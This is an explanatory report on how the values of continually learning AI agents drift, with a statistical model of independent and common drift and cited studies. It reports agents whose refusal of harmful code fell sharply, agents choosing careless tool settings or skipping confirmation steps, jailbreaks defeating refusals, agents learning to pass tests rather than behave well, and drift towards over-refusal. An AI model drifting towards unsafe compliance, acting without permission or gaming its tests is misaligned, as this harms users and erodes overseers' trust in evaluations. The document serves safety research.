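# Independent and common value drift in populations of continually learning AI agents, and what resets and averaging can correct

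## How deployed agents keep learning, and what it means for their values to drift

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a customer database, for carrying out multi-step tasks. Companies usually run many copies of one trained model and give each copy its own users, files and tasks. At first the copies differ only in their assignments. If they keep learning from their work, they begin to differ in what they know and how they work, and possibly also in what they favour, refuse or pursue. Value drift is a change, after deployment, in an agent's measured dispositions to favour, refuse or pursue things. Agents may drift independently, each for its own reasons, so that their values spread apart, or something they share may push them all in the same direction. A remedy that works well for one kind of drift can be useless for the other.

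### Where an agent keeps what it learns

Continual learning means that a system keeps changing its behaviour in response to experience after its makers have released it, and that these changes persist. A model that spends longer on a hard question may answer it better, but the model itself is unchanged afterwards. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Continual Learning in Transition*, where learning after deployment requires that the system write something back into itself that can influence its later behaviour.

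Their survey describes three stores. The innermost is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. Weights are the hardest to change, because changing them takes further training, but the model recalls what they hold most reliably. The next store is memory kept outside the model in files, notes and databases. The agent writes to it while working and later retrieves what looks relevant. Writing to this memory is easy, and a person can read and edit it, but a note has no effect if the agent fails to retrieve it. The outermost store is the current context, the text in front of the model while it works, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the output of its tools. Context affects the model immediately, but it has a hard limit on length and is the most volatile store.

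Some papers define learning more narrowly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document from memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) likewise treats external notes as an engineering substitute for durable learning. The wider sense is more useful for studying drift, because behaviour can shift through any of the three stores. *Memento-Skills* (2026), for instance, describes an agent that rewrites a library of skills after each task, which changes its choices while its weights stay fixed.

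As of late 2026, the weights of most deployed systems stay fixed between releases. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, describes language models in deployment as "largely static". One cause is catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to overwrite old knowledge as it learns new information. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* adds that hostile users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on every piece of feedback. Google's proposal would give a model an offline phase in which recent information moves from short-term components into long-term weights, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats this as a design that has not shipped yet.

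Deployed agents do most of their lasting learning in stored memory, which can greatly improve their performance. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights kept notes on the verdicts and corrections that its ordinary work produced. With Mistral Large, its success rate on single attempts was 2.6 times that of a baseline that only looked things up in a static collection. Commercial products also use stored memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory files that a developer can keep separately for each user or share among many agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a research preview of "dreaming", a feature that reviews past sessions on a schedule and rewrites the memory, carrying lessons from one agent to others.

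The coding tool Cursor is an exception because its model's weights do change. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company turns users' reactions to its Composer model into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Composer's copies do not learn separately, though. Each update combines the reactions of many users, and any side effect is released with it.

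Context changes in every deployed system, but on its own it has no effect after a task ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts episodic agents, which discard what they picked up during a task when it ends, with always-on agents, whose next action depends on state from earlier tasks. An episodic agent with fixed weights starts every task from its launch state, so it cannot drift over months as an always-on agent can.

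### Values as measured dispositions

Drift can be studied in terms of dispositions, without assuming the inner life that the word "values" suggests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines a disposition as a stable tendency to behave in a particular way, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, and disposition drift as any change in such a tendency.

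To measure an agent's readiness to refuse harmful requests, for example, a tester gives the agent a fixed list of clearly harmful requests and counts the refusals. Kaplan uses 35 questions from HarmBench, a standard collection. The agent's value score is the percentage it refuses now minus the percentage it refused at launch, so every agent starts at zero. An agent that refused 80% at launch and refuses 73% today has a score of −7.

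Scores can move much further than that. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software problems, distilling strategies as it went. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its own strategy notes in context, it refused 54.4%, a value score of −45, although its weights had not changed. The share of these requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

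Refusals thus fell by 45 points, while successful attacks rose by only 20. If the two outcomes are mutually exclusive, the agent neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of the cases. Success requires both competence and willingness, but a value score should measure only willingness. An agent that forgets a programming language after months of legal work has lost a skill, but its values may not have changed. Skills and values often deteriorate together, however. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark on which training a model on a series of new tasks eroded both its general ability and its safety alignment, which is unsurprising because the same weights hold both. A tester who finds that an agent no longer refuses a request therefore has to check that the agent still understands it.

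A score of zero on this scale means only that the agent behaves as it did at launch. A score of +10 is an improvement if the launch model complied too readily, but a change for the worse if it already refused harmless requests, so the score alone is not enough to tell whether the agent has improved. Agents can drift in either direction. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents became less safe while learning from entirely benign experience, and experience that included refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour but led the agents to refuse too much.

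What a study counts as drift also depends on the baseline it uses. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated societies of conversing personas, each with an assigned profile of cultural values, and counted a persona as having drifted if its overall position differed from its position in its first two conversations. Even in the least stable model, Gemma-4-E4B, only 6.4% of personas drifted on the strict criterion. Yet the distribution of values across the population had moved away from the one the experimenters assigned. The individual measure starts from the first two conversations and the population measure from the assigned profiles, so a shift during those first conversations shows up only in the population measure. Testers can avoid this gap by recording a baseline at launch, before the agents have any experience.

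### Why a test at launch expires

Safety testing has mostly assumed that a model stays the same after testing, so the results hold until the next version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates how this assumption fails with an imaginary coding assistant that passes its refusal tests and then learns from its users. Some users object to refusals, often for legitimate professional reasons, and are happier when the assistant complies. Over thousands of interactions, its threshold for refusing shifts without anyone attacking it, and the original test results no longer describe the assistant people are using.

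An evaluation has to cover the agent's memory as well as its model to remain valid, although the same essay holds that frozen weights are enough. The fall from 99.4% to 54.4% that Shao and colleagues measured happened with frozen weights.

Testing an agent for drift at intervals requires separating changes in the agent from changes in its inputs. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) ran agents with and without memory on the same stream of emails, and the agents with memory committed more safety violations. But the emails changed over time, so the growing number of violations could have come from accumulated memory, a different mix of messages, or both. The paper then put one fixed set of test questions to saved copies of the memory from different dates. Testing saved copies also keeps the questions out of the live agent's experience, from which it might learn to pass tests rather than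 to behave well.

Test settings have to stay fixed too. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave answers that shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately in one small model, but anyone who tests an agent with reasoning at launch and without it a month later could mistake a change of setting for a change in the agent.

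At launch, a single test covers every copy of an agent because the copies are identical. Once a thousand copies have learned separately, they differ from one another, so each one needs its own test.

### Five agents, two patterns

Suppose a firm starts five agents, A to E, from a model that refuses 80 of 100 test requests, and measures their value scores after one month and after four. The invented figures below show two possible outcomes. The population mean is the average of the five scores at one time. The spread is their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically are from that average.

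| | A | B | C | D | E | Population mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cases, at launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fanning out, month 1 | +3 | −1 | 0 | −3 | +1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fanning out, month 4 | +7 | −1 | +1 | −5 | +3 | +1 | 4.0 |
| Rising together, month 1 | +2 | +3 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +2 | 0.6 |
| Rising together, month 4 | +9 | +7 | +8 | +9 | +7 | +8 | 0.9 |

The agents' distances from the mean of +1 are 6, −2, 0, −6 and 2. The squares of these distances average 16, so the spread is the square root of 16, or 4.0.

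In the population that fans out, the mean has hardly moved, so reporting only the mean would hide the fact that agent A now refuses 87 of the 100 requests and agent D refuses 75. In the population that rises together, the spread is small, and a check that only compared the agents with one another would miss that they are all well away from where they began. Looking at a single agent isn't enough to tell which pattern it belongs to, since agent A in the first population and agent B in the second are both at +7.

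Noise can look like the first pattern. If a model refuses each of 100 requests with a probability of 0.8, its count of refusals will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4, the same as the spread in the table, even though the model hasn't changed. Kaplan therefore begins with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much apparent drift is noise. The scores in the table represent averages over enough runs to make this noise negligible.

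### Two meanings of "drift"

The word "drift" has nearly opposite meanings in two fields that the study of such populations draws on. In the statistics of random walks, drift is the rate at which the average changes. The number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses, for example, has a drift of one half per toss, and the random scatter around that line is not part of the drift. In genetics, drift is random change in how common a gene variant is, as opposed to change caused by selection. A statistician looking at the table would say that the second population has a drift of two points a month and the first has almost none, while a geneticist would say that the first is drifting and would suspect selection in the second.

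Here value drift means any change in an agent's measured dispositions since launch, whether random or directed. Independent drift consists of changes that have separate causes for each agent and unrelated directions, so the population spreads out. Common drift is the part of the change that all agents share. The distinction depends on whether the causes are shared, not on whether they are random or steady. A faulty update that affects every agent at once produces common drift even if nobody could have predicted its direction. Steady pressure from one user on one agent has a clear direction, but it adds to independent drift as long as other users push their agents in unrelated directions.

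Operators can undo such changes in two general ways. A reset returns an agent's weights, memory or context to a saved earlier state, as when a developer uses the rollback function in Anthropic's memory product. Re-aggregation combines what the agents have learned, usually by averaging their changes, and gives every agent the result. If value scores averaged as neatly as the numbers in the table, re-aggregation at month 4 would put every agent in the first population at +1 and every agent in the second at +8.

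## A model of independent and common drift

Four terms are enough to produce both patterns in the five-agent table, and any mixture of them. In week t, the value score of agent i changes by

m + c(t) + b(i) + e(i,t).

Here m is the common trend, a push that is the same for every agent in every week. The common shock, c(t), changes from week to week and can push in either direction, but it is the same for all agents, as when they all receive a faulty update. The individual tendency, b(i), is a steady push on agent i alone, for example from a user who always approves of one kind of answer. Independent noise, e(i,t), covers whatever else happens to agent i in week t and takes a new value for every agent and every week.

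Shocks, tendencies and noise each average zero. Their "size" is their standard deviation, which is s for the shocks, τ for the tendencies and σ for the noise. Setting the averages to zero doesn't make the model less general. If the tendencies in a population averaged +0.02 a week, that 0.02 would be part of the common trend.

Biologists use a simpler version of this model for fossils. *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) reviews Hunt's model, in which a trait changes by random steps with a set mean and variance. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), Lam and colleagues took a similar approach to AI agents, treating alignment drift as diffusion. They found that agents moved away from their initial state at a rate proportional to the variance of their experience. Their simulated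 agents had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, a figure the survey accepts only as an order of magnitude.

### What each term does over time

Every agent starts at zero, so its score after t weeks is the sum of t weekly changes. The common trend adds m·t to every score, so it shifts the population mean by the same amount without changing the spread.

Common shocks partly cancel, because some are positive and some negative. The variances of independent shocks add, so the sum of t shocks has a variance of s²t and a standard deviation of s√t. The population therefore typically drifts only twice as far in four times as many weeks. Every agent receives the same shocks, so the spread is again unchanged.

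Independent noise adds up in the same way, except that each agent has its own sum. One agent's score has a standard deviation of σ√t, and because the sums differ between agents, σ√t is also the spread. Averaging N independent sums divides the variance by N, so the mean has a standard deviation of only σ√(t/N). In continual-learning theory, *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) applies the same random-walk rule to tasks that keep changing, where the expected squared distance between the best settings at two dates grows in proportion to the time between them.

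An individual tendency pushes an agent the same way every week, so its effects never cancel over time. After t weeks, agent i has moved b(i)·t, and the spread across agents is τt. The tendencies of N agents will not average exactly zero, so the mean is off by about τt/√N.

| Term | Population mean after t weeks | Spread after t weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Common trend, m | moves by m·t | 0 |
| Common shocks, size s | wanders by s√t | 0 |
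| Individual tendencies, size τ | off by about τt/√N | τt |
| Independent noise, size σ | wanders by σ√(t/N) | σ√t |

If noise and tendencies are both present, their variances add, giving a between-agent variance of σ²t + τ²t². The noise term grows with time and the tendency term with the square of time, so the tendency term is larger after (σ/τ)² weeks, however small the tendencies are.

### A thousand agents after 100 weeks

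This example has N = 1,000 agents and t = 100 weeks, with only one term of the model acting at a time. Independent noise has size 0.5 points a week, the common trend is +0.05, common shocks have size 0.5, and individual tendencies have size 0.05.

Noise produces a spread of 0.5 × √100 = 5 points among the agents and typically moves their mean by 0.5 × √(100/1,000), or about 0.16. The trend moves every agent to exactly +5. Shocks move all the agents to the same value, typically 5 points above or below zero. Tendencies produce a spread of 0.05 × 100 = 5 points, and the mean is again about 0.16 from zero.

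Each term alone therefore moves a typical agent about 5 points (strictly, the root-mean-square distance from zero is 5). As with the five agents, the cause can't be inferred from one score, and even an agent's complete history could mislead. Ergon shows two simulated series from one system with an average step of +0.1 and a step variance of 10. Both look like steady trends, but in opposite directions. Over his 1,000 time steps, the trend adds up to 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 100, so a series can easily end far below its start despite the upward trend.

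The ratio of trend to noise depends on how long the test runs. In the first week of the 1,000-agent example, noise moves an agent by 0.5 and the trend moves it by 0.05. The two are equal at week 100, and after that the trend is larger. *Through Time and Across Traits*, an article on human evolution, makes the same point about fossils, where a weak but persistent pressure looks like noise at fine resolution and like a trend at coarse resolution.

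The population gives much better evidence than one agent does. A mean near zero with a spread of 5 suggests noise or tendencies, while a mean of +5 with no spread suggests a trend or shocks. Distinguishing noise from tendencies, or a trend from shocks, requires measurements at a second date. For example, noise produces a spread of 2.5 at week 25 and 7.1 at week 200, while tendencies produce a spread of 1.25 at week 25 and 10 at week 200.

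All of this relies on a baseline from launch. Biologists often lack such a baseline, and *Practical Guide and Review of Fossil Tip-Dating in Phylogenetics* notes that researchers cannot identify a trend under the classical random-walk model unless the family tree includes extinct samples. Living species alone can show how far they have spread from one another, but not whether they have all shifted in the same direction.

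Agents can have a common trend without influencing one another. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* describes an experiment in which 24 separate lineages, all started from a single viral clone, grew for about 25 generations in conditions that let harmful mutations accumulate. The lineages had no contact, yet their average fitness fell while the variance between them rose. They had a common trend because they started from the same clone and random mutations were more likely to harm than to help. Copies of one model doing similar work could have a common trend for a similar reason, with random variation around it.

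### A danger line at 10 points

Suppose the score measures a trait that is worse at higher levels, such as readiness to take irreversible actions without asking permission, and that an agent scoring above +10 is dangerous. How many of the 1,000 agents are dangerous?

| Only term at work | Over +10 at week 100 | Over +10 at week 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | about 23 | about 79 |
| Individual tendencies | about 23 | about 159 |
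| Common trend | none | all 1,000 arrive at the line |
| Common shocks | none, or all 1,000 (a 2.3% chance) | none, or all 1,000 (a 7.9% chance) |

With noise, scores at week 100 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The line is two standard deviations above the mean, so 2.3% of agents are past it. By week 200 the standard deviation has grown to 7.1, so the line is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean and 7.9% of agents are past it. The population mean is still within a fraction of a point of zero, so a mean near zero is not evidence that the agents are safe.

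Under the common trend, no agents are dangerous at week 100, which makes it look milder than independent drift, but the entire population reaches the danger threshold together at week 200. An operator who relied on the first dangerous agent as a warning would therefore get no warning before the others became dangerous too.

The expected number of dangerous agents at week 100 is 23 with either common shocks or independent noise, but the distributions differ. With independent noise, a population almost certainly has about two dozen dangerous agents. With common shocks, 97.7% of populations have none, and in the rest all 1,000 agents are dangerous. Which is worse depends on whether the firm can more easily handle a small, steady number of dangerous agents or a small chance that all of them become dangerous at once.

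Noise and tendencies also give the same count at week 100, but the 23 agents differ in how they move afterwards. An agent that noise has carried past +10 is as likely to move down as up the following week. One that got there through its own tendency is rising by more than 0.1 points a week and will be past +20 by week 200. Noise can also carry an agent past +10 and back again, so a count on one date misses some of the agents that crossed. With weekly tests, about 40 of the 1,000 would have been past +10 at some point in the first 100 weeks.

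Noise and the trend together put more agents over the line than their separate counts suggest, so a modest common trend is much more dangerous in a population that has already spread out. At week 100, the mean is +5 and the spread is 5, so the line is one standard deviation above the mean and about 159 agents are over it. Noise alone would have put 23 there, and the trend alone would have put none. At week 200, 500 agents are over the line.

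These comparisons assume that there is a line. If harm were strictly proportional to the score, and an overcautious agent made up for a reckless one, independent drift would do no net harm and only the mean would matter. That may be roughly right for some dispositions, but an agent that asks too often before deleting files does not restore the files that another agent has deleted.

### Partly shared changes

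Real populations are likely to fall between the extremes, with each agent's change partly its own and partly shared. The correlation ρ between two agents' changes measures how much they share: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Let v be the variance of one agent's total change, and suppose every pair of agents has the same ρ. The sum of N changes then has N variances of v and N(N − 1) covariances of ρv. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

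(v/N)(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, prove this formula for language-model agents that debate a question, treating each answer as a noisy estimate of the truth. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026), on forecasting financial returns, writes it as ρv + (1 − ρ)v/N and notes that it matches the variance of an equally weighted portfolio of N assets. The part that agents do not share, (1 − ρ)v/N, shrinks towards zero as N grows. The shared part, ρv, does not depend on N, so adding agents cannot bring the variance below it.

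For a population with only common shocks and independent noise, ρ is s²/(s² + σ²), and the floor is the variance of the accumulated shocks. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the errors of AI judges in the same way, into a component c that all judges share and a component u specific to each judge. Averaging J judges divides the variance of u by J but leaves the variance of c unchanged. Disagreement between judges depends only on u, so it does not measure the shared component, and the same is true of the spread between agents.

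Very small correlations matter when N is large. The table fixes the typical displacement of one agent at 5 points (v = 25) and varies only ρ. The last column gives N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), the number of independent agents whose average would drift equally far.

| ρ | Wander of the mean | Spread | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 5.00 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 4.97 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 4.74 | 9.9 |
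| 0.5 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 1 |

When common shocks are a tenth of the size of the noise, the correlation is 0.01. This more than triples the wander of the mean but reduces the spread only from 5.00 to 4.97, which no tester would notice. At ρ = 0.1, increasing the population from a thousand agents to a million would reduce the wander only from 1.59 to 1.58.

The size of ρ for value drift is still unknown, but studies have measured how strongly AI judges' errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label pairs of sentences and compared their labels with the majority of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. Hossain, Yousefi and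 Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open-weight models and 0.56 among three frontier models from different companies. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Those correlations are between errors on the same questions. Deployed agents face different users and tasks, which should lower the correlation. But a firm's agents are usually copies of one model, so they are less diverse than Kohli's panel. These results don't determine ρ for a deployed population, but they make it hard to assume that ρ is zero. At N = 1,000, a ρ much above 0.001 already matters.

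The formula misses a common trend, because ρ measures only the unpredictable part of what agents share. A fixed push of +0.05 a week has no variance, so a population with that trend and independent noise has a ρ of zero even though it is drifting toward the line.

### Agents grouped around shared stores

Agents may share influences within groups but not across the whole population. A firm might run 1,000 agents on ten memory stores, one for each department, with 100 agents reading from and writing to each. A misleading lesson in the legal department's store would affect only the 100 agents that use it.

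To represent shared stores, the model needs another term, a shock that hits all agents attached to one store and is independent between stores. Averaging over k stores of equal size divides the variance of these shocks by k, while the variance of the noise peculiar to each agent is still divided by N. If the store-level shocks have size 0.5 a week, each department is typically 5 points from zero at week 100. With ten stores, the mean of the firm's thousand agents is typically 5/√10, or 1.6 points, from zero. It would be 0.16 points if the same shocks hit each agent independently, and 5 points if all the agents shared one store.

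Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of breastfeeding support with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. The trial could recruit more women per team but could not create more teams. If outcomes within a team had a correlation of 0.005, 22 women per team would have been enough to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% with the usual 80% probability. At a correlation of 0.07, no number of women per team would have been enough, and the smallest detectable rise was 12 percentage points. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* shows that this limit applies only while the number of groups is fixed. Similarly, a firm can reduce the wander of the mean by splitting its stores, but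 adding agents to existing stores leaves it almost unchanged.

Splitting the agents among separate stores does not reduce the expected number of dangerous agents, which is still 23 at week 100. With ten stores, there is a 21% chance that at least one is over the line, in which case at least 100 agents are over it together. With 100 stores of ten agents each, the chance that at least one store is over the line rises to 90%, but usually only a few dozen agents are over it.

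Two populations with the same average correlation can differ greatly in how many of their agents are over the line at once. Across all pairs of agents in the ten-store population, ρ averages about 0.1, and the population's mean wanders as far as it would if every pair had a correlation of 0.1. In the evenly correlated population, the number of agents over the line at week 100 mostly lies between about 7 and 38. With ten stores, it is zero four times out of five and otherwise 100 or more. Hossain and colleagues found the same problem with their judges. When errors were concentrated in a subgroup, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. The average ρ is enough to predict how far the mean wanders, but an operator who wants to know how many agents could fail together has to know which agents share what.

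### Where the assumptions may fail

The model assumes that each week's change is added to an agent's score and does not depend on the current score or on what other agents are doing. *Detecting Non-Brownian Trait Evolution in Adaptive Radiations* lists similar assumptions in the standard model of trait evolution, where species evolve independently and their traits have no bounds, so variance grows linearly with time.

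The model also assumes a bell curve, which is fairly safe for noise. The sum of 100 independent weekly changes is close to a bell curve for almost any distribution of a single week's change, provided that a few enormous jumps do not dominate. This does not apply to individual tendencies, because each agent has only one. If every tendency were either +0.05 or −0.05, the spread at week 100 would still be 5, but half the agents would be at +5, half at −5, and none over the line. At week 200, 500 agents would reach it at once. The counts of 23 and 159 for tendencies therefore depend on how users' influences are distributed, which a firm would have to measure.

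Weekly changes may also depend on earlier ones. *Agent Drift* (2026) argues that drift reinforces itself, because an agent's altered behaviour enters the shared memory that shapes its next actions. Scores would then spread faster than σ√t. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for the opposite. It tracked how far models strayed from a reference model over a single conversation, and the distance levelled off, as if something pulled them back. The paper studied lost context, which it distinguishes from a change in values, so its result does not show that value drift over months would level off. Real scores also have limits, so an agent that refused 80% of test requests at launch can never score above +20.

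Interaction between agents could be the most serious problem for the model, because it can turn independent drift into common drift. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026), populations of GPT-4o agents settled on a name for something by learning from one another's choices. Agents with no initial preference still came to agree, because one agent's arbitrary choice served as evidence for the next. The four-term model divides one agent's noise by 1,000 in the population mean and assumes it has no effect on the other 999 agents, but when agents copy one another, that noise can shift all of them.

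## Drift from each agent's own experience

An agent that never copies another still changes as it works. Its outputs vary by chance, its tasks arrive in a particular order, its memory fills up, and its user reacts to what it does. In the four-term model, these private influences are independent noise if they change from week to week, or an individual tendency if they stay with the agent.

### Four private sources

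Random sampling affects almost every deployed system. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then draws one, so two copies of an agent with the same task will usually write different text. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed models, mostly GPT-4o-mini, their own output for 30 steps, added each reply to a growing transcript, and sorted the final texts into clusters by content. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Chance alone can therefore separate identical agents within 30 steps, although a difference in content doesn't show that the model's values changed.

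Such a difference becomes drift only if the agent keeps it. Kaplanski also inserted new text partway through some runs to see whether its effect would last. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs given a 400-token insertion (about 300 words) left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. When the loop kept the whole transcript, this figure passed 50% for insertions of about the same length and reached 75–80% at 1,500 tokens. An agent that clears its context after every task should likewise lose most of its chance deviations, while one that saves a summary of each task will keep some of them.

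The order of tasks is another source of noise. What an agent learns from its tenth task can depend on the first nine, and if the agent learns by updating its weights, later training can overwrite what it learned earlier. If each agent gets its tasks in a random order, the resulting differences between agents have no systematic direction.

A memory that only one agent reads can turn noise into a tendency. Suppose an agent happens to skip a confirmation step, the job goes well, and the agent writes down that confirmation is unnecessary. Skipping the step was an accident, but the note is still there the next week, and it has the same effect every time the agent retrieves it. (If a thousand agents read that file, the accident would push all of them.)

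Feedback from one user shifts an agent in a consistent direction from the beginning, because the user's preferences are mostly the same in every session. Someone who dislikes questions will reward the agent each time it goes ahead without asking. The user's moods and one-off projects add noise to this trend.

### How far apart identical models end up

The best evidence on how the order of training examples affects a model comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 small, separately pretrained models, three for each of 25 collections of text. They then trained two copies of each model on the same safety examples, changing only the order. They tested all 150 copies on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get around a model's refusals, and recorded how often each copy failed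 to refuse each prompt.

Two versions of the same pretrained model failed on nearly the same prompts. Their failure rates had a correlation of 0.984 across prompts, after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models from two pretraining runs on the same text and 0.779 for models pretrained on different text.

The order of examples had more effect on how often a model failed overall. It accounted for 19% of the variance between models in average failure rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 49% for the text. Chang and colleagues also report that a single model's average typically lies 3.44 percentage points from the mean for its collection of text. Together, these figures imply that order alone produces a standard deviation of about 2 points.

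The two versions are like two agents that start out identical and then learn the same lessons in a different order. Deployed agents also learn different lessons, so their spread should normally be larger than 2 points, although results from models with a billion parameters may not carry over to much larger ones. The correlation of 0.984 compares the models' finished behaviour, much of which both versions inherited, whereas ρ in the four-term model compares the changes since launch, so 0.984 shouldn't be used as ρ.

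Small differences can also grow during long training. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice, with the same initial weights and the same text in the same order. Only the hardware, the software and tiny variations in how the processors carried out the arithmetic could differ. After identical safety training, models from the original run and the two repeats had an average correlation of 0.844. That is much closer to the 0.814 for separate runs on the same text than to the 0.985 for two versions of one pretrained model. Far more is still undetermined in a model that starts from random weights than in a trained agent, so this doesn't show that deployed agents will diverge as much. But it suggests that agents whose weights keep changing may become less similar than they are after a short period of training.

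In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured a wider set of dispositions, scoring models on 32 cognitive biases from −1 to 1. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three random seeds each. One bias was the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did, and some biases were near zero with one seed and strong with another.

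Averaging the bias scores over the three seeds recovered part of a common pattern. The averages correlated at 0.49 with the scores of the original fine-tuned OLMo model and at 0.59 with those of the original T5 model. These correlations are moderate and come from only three seeds, but they fit the four-term model.

### Personal memories that change tool calls

An agent's individual tendencies can come from memories unrelated to its work. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested this with 105 professional tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each task required the agent to call a software tool and choose its settings. One set of memories revealed a trait, such as impatience or thrift, through episodes from the user's private life. A neutral set matched it in length and detail but revealed no such trait. In one task, the agent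 had to merge a large product catalogue for a user who liked to skim novels, and the risk was that it would choose "quick" validation instead of "comprehensive".

For each task, the experimenters listed the settings where a wrong value could cause harm. The degradation rate is the share of these settings for which the agent chose a worse value with memories than without them. Across eight models, the rate was 0.05–0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38–0.83 with biased ones. Subtracting each model's neutral rate from its biased rate leaves 0.33–0.78, which is the effect of the memories' content rather than of having memories at all.

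Some of this effect came from shared vocabulary, since a memory about doing things quickly can lead an agent to choose a setting named "quick". To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues gave each task biased memories from another task that reflected the same trait but shared none of its wording. The effect kept 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. It also persisted with three common memory systems, which often dropped the personal context when they stored a preference, so it looked like a general instruction. A system prompt telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still well above the neutral rate of 0.07.

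In Llama 3.3 70B, the biased memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to show the trait in question. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 affected calls.

The benchmark is a deliberate worst case, so these rates don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. A language model wrote the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. However, the weakness can also affect real tools. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools as having susceptible settings. The experimenters built similar scenarios for 50 of the flagged tools, and the agent's choices changed in 42 of them.

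The steady weekly push in the four-term model may be a poor match for the timing of such a tendency. Dabas and colleagues found that even a small proportion of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect. An agent might therefore shift soon after it stores its first few memories of an impatient user and change little after that. In a population of such agents, the spread would rise quickly and then level off.

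The tendencies also may not average to zero. All five traits in the benchmark pushed agents towards less careful settings, and the benchmark included no memories from unusually cautious users. If hurried users outnumber cautious ones in a real population, private memories will on average push agents towards carelessness. This push is a common trend, even though no two agents read the same memory.

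### Separate lessons that point the same way

Drift is independent only if agents drift in unrelated directions. Keeping agents apart separates the causes of their drift but does not ensure that the directions are unrelated, because agents that never communicate usually still share a starting model and learning rule, and often receive the same kind of reward.

A shared starting model can determine which way agents drift. Itzhak and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved OLMo and T5 in opposite directions on some biases. One measure of belief bias, the tendency to let prior beliefs affect judgements of whether an argument is valid, rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 but fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. When they swapped the training data, most models built on T5 still had positive scores and most built on OLMo still had negative ones, so the direction depended more on the starting model than on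 the training data.

The same was true across all 32 biases. The models clustered more tightly when grouped by pretrained model than by fine-tuning data, with silhouette scores of 0.104 and 0.028 respectively. A silhouette score measures how much closer each item is to its own group than to the other groups, and its maximum is 1. Both groupings were therefore weak, but the pattern held in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. The datasets were all general collections of instructions, and more specialised data might have more influence. Still, many copies of one model could respond similarly to different experiences.

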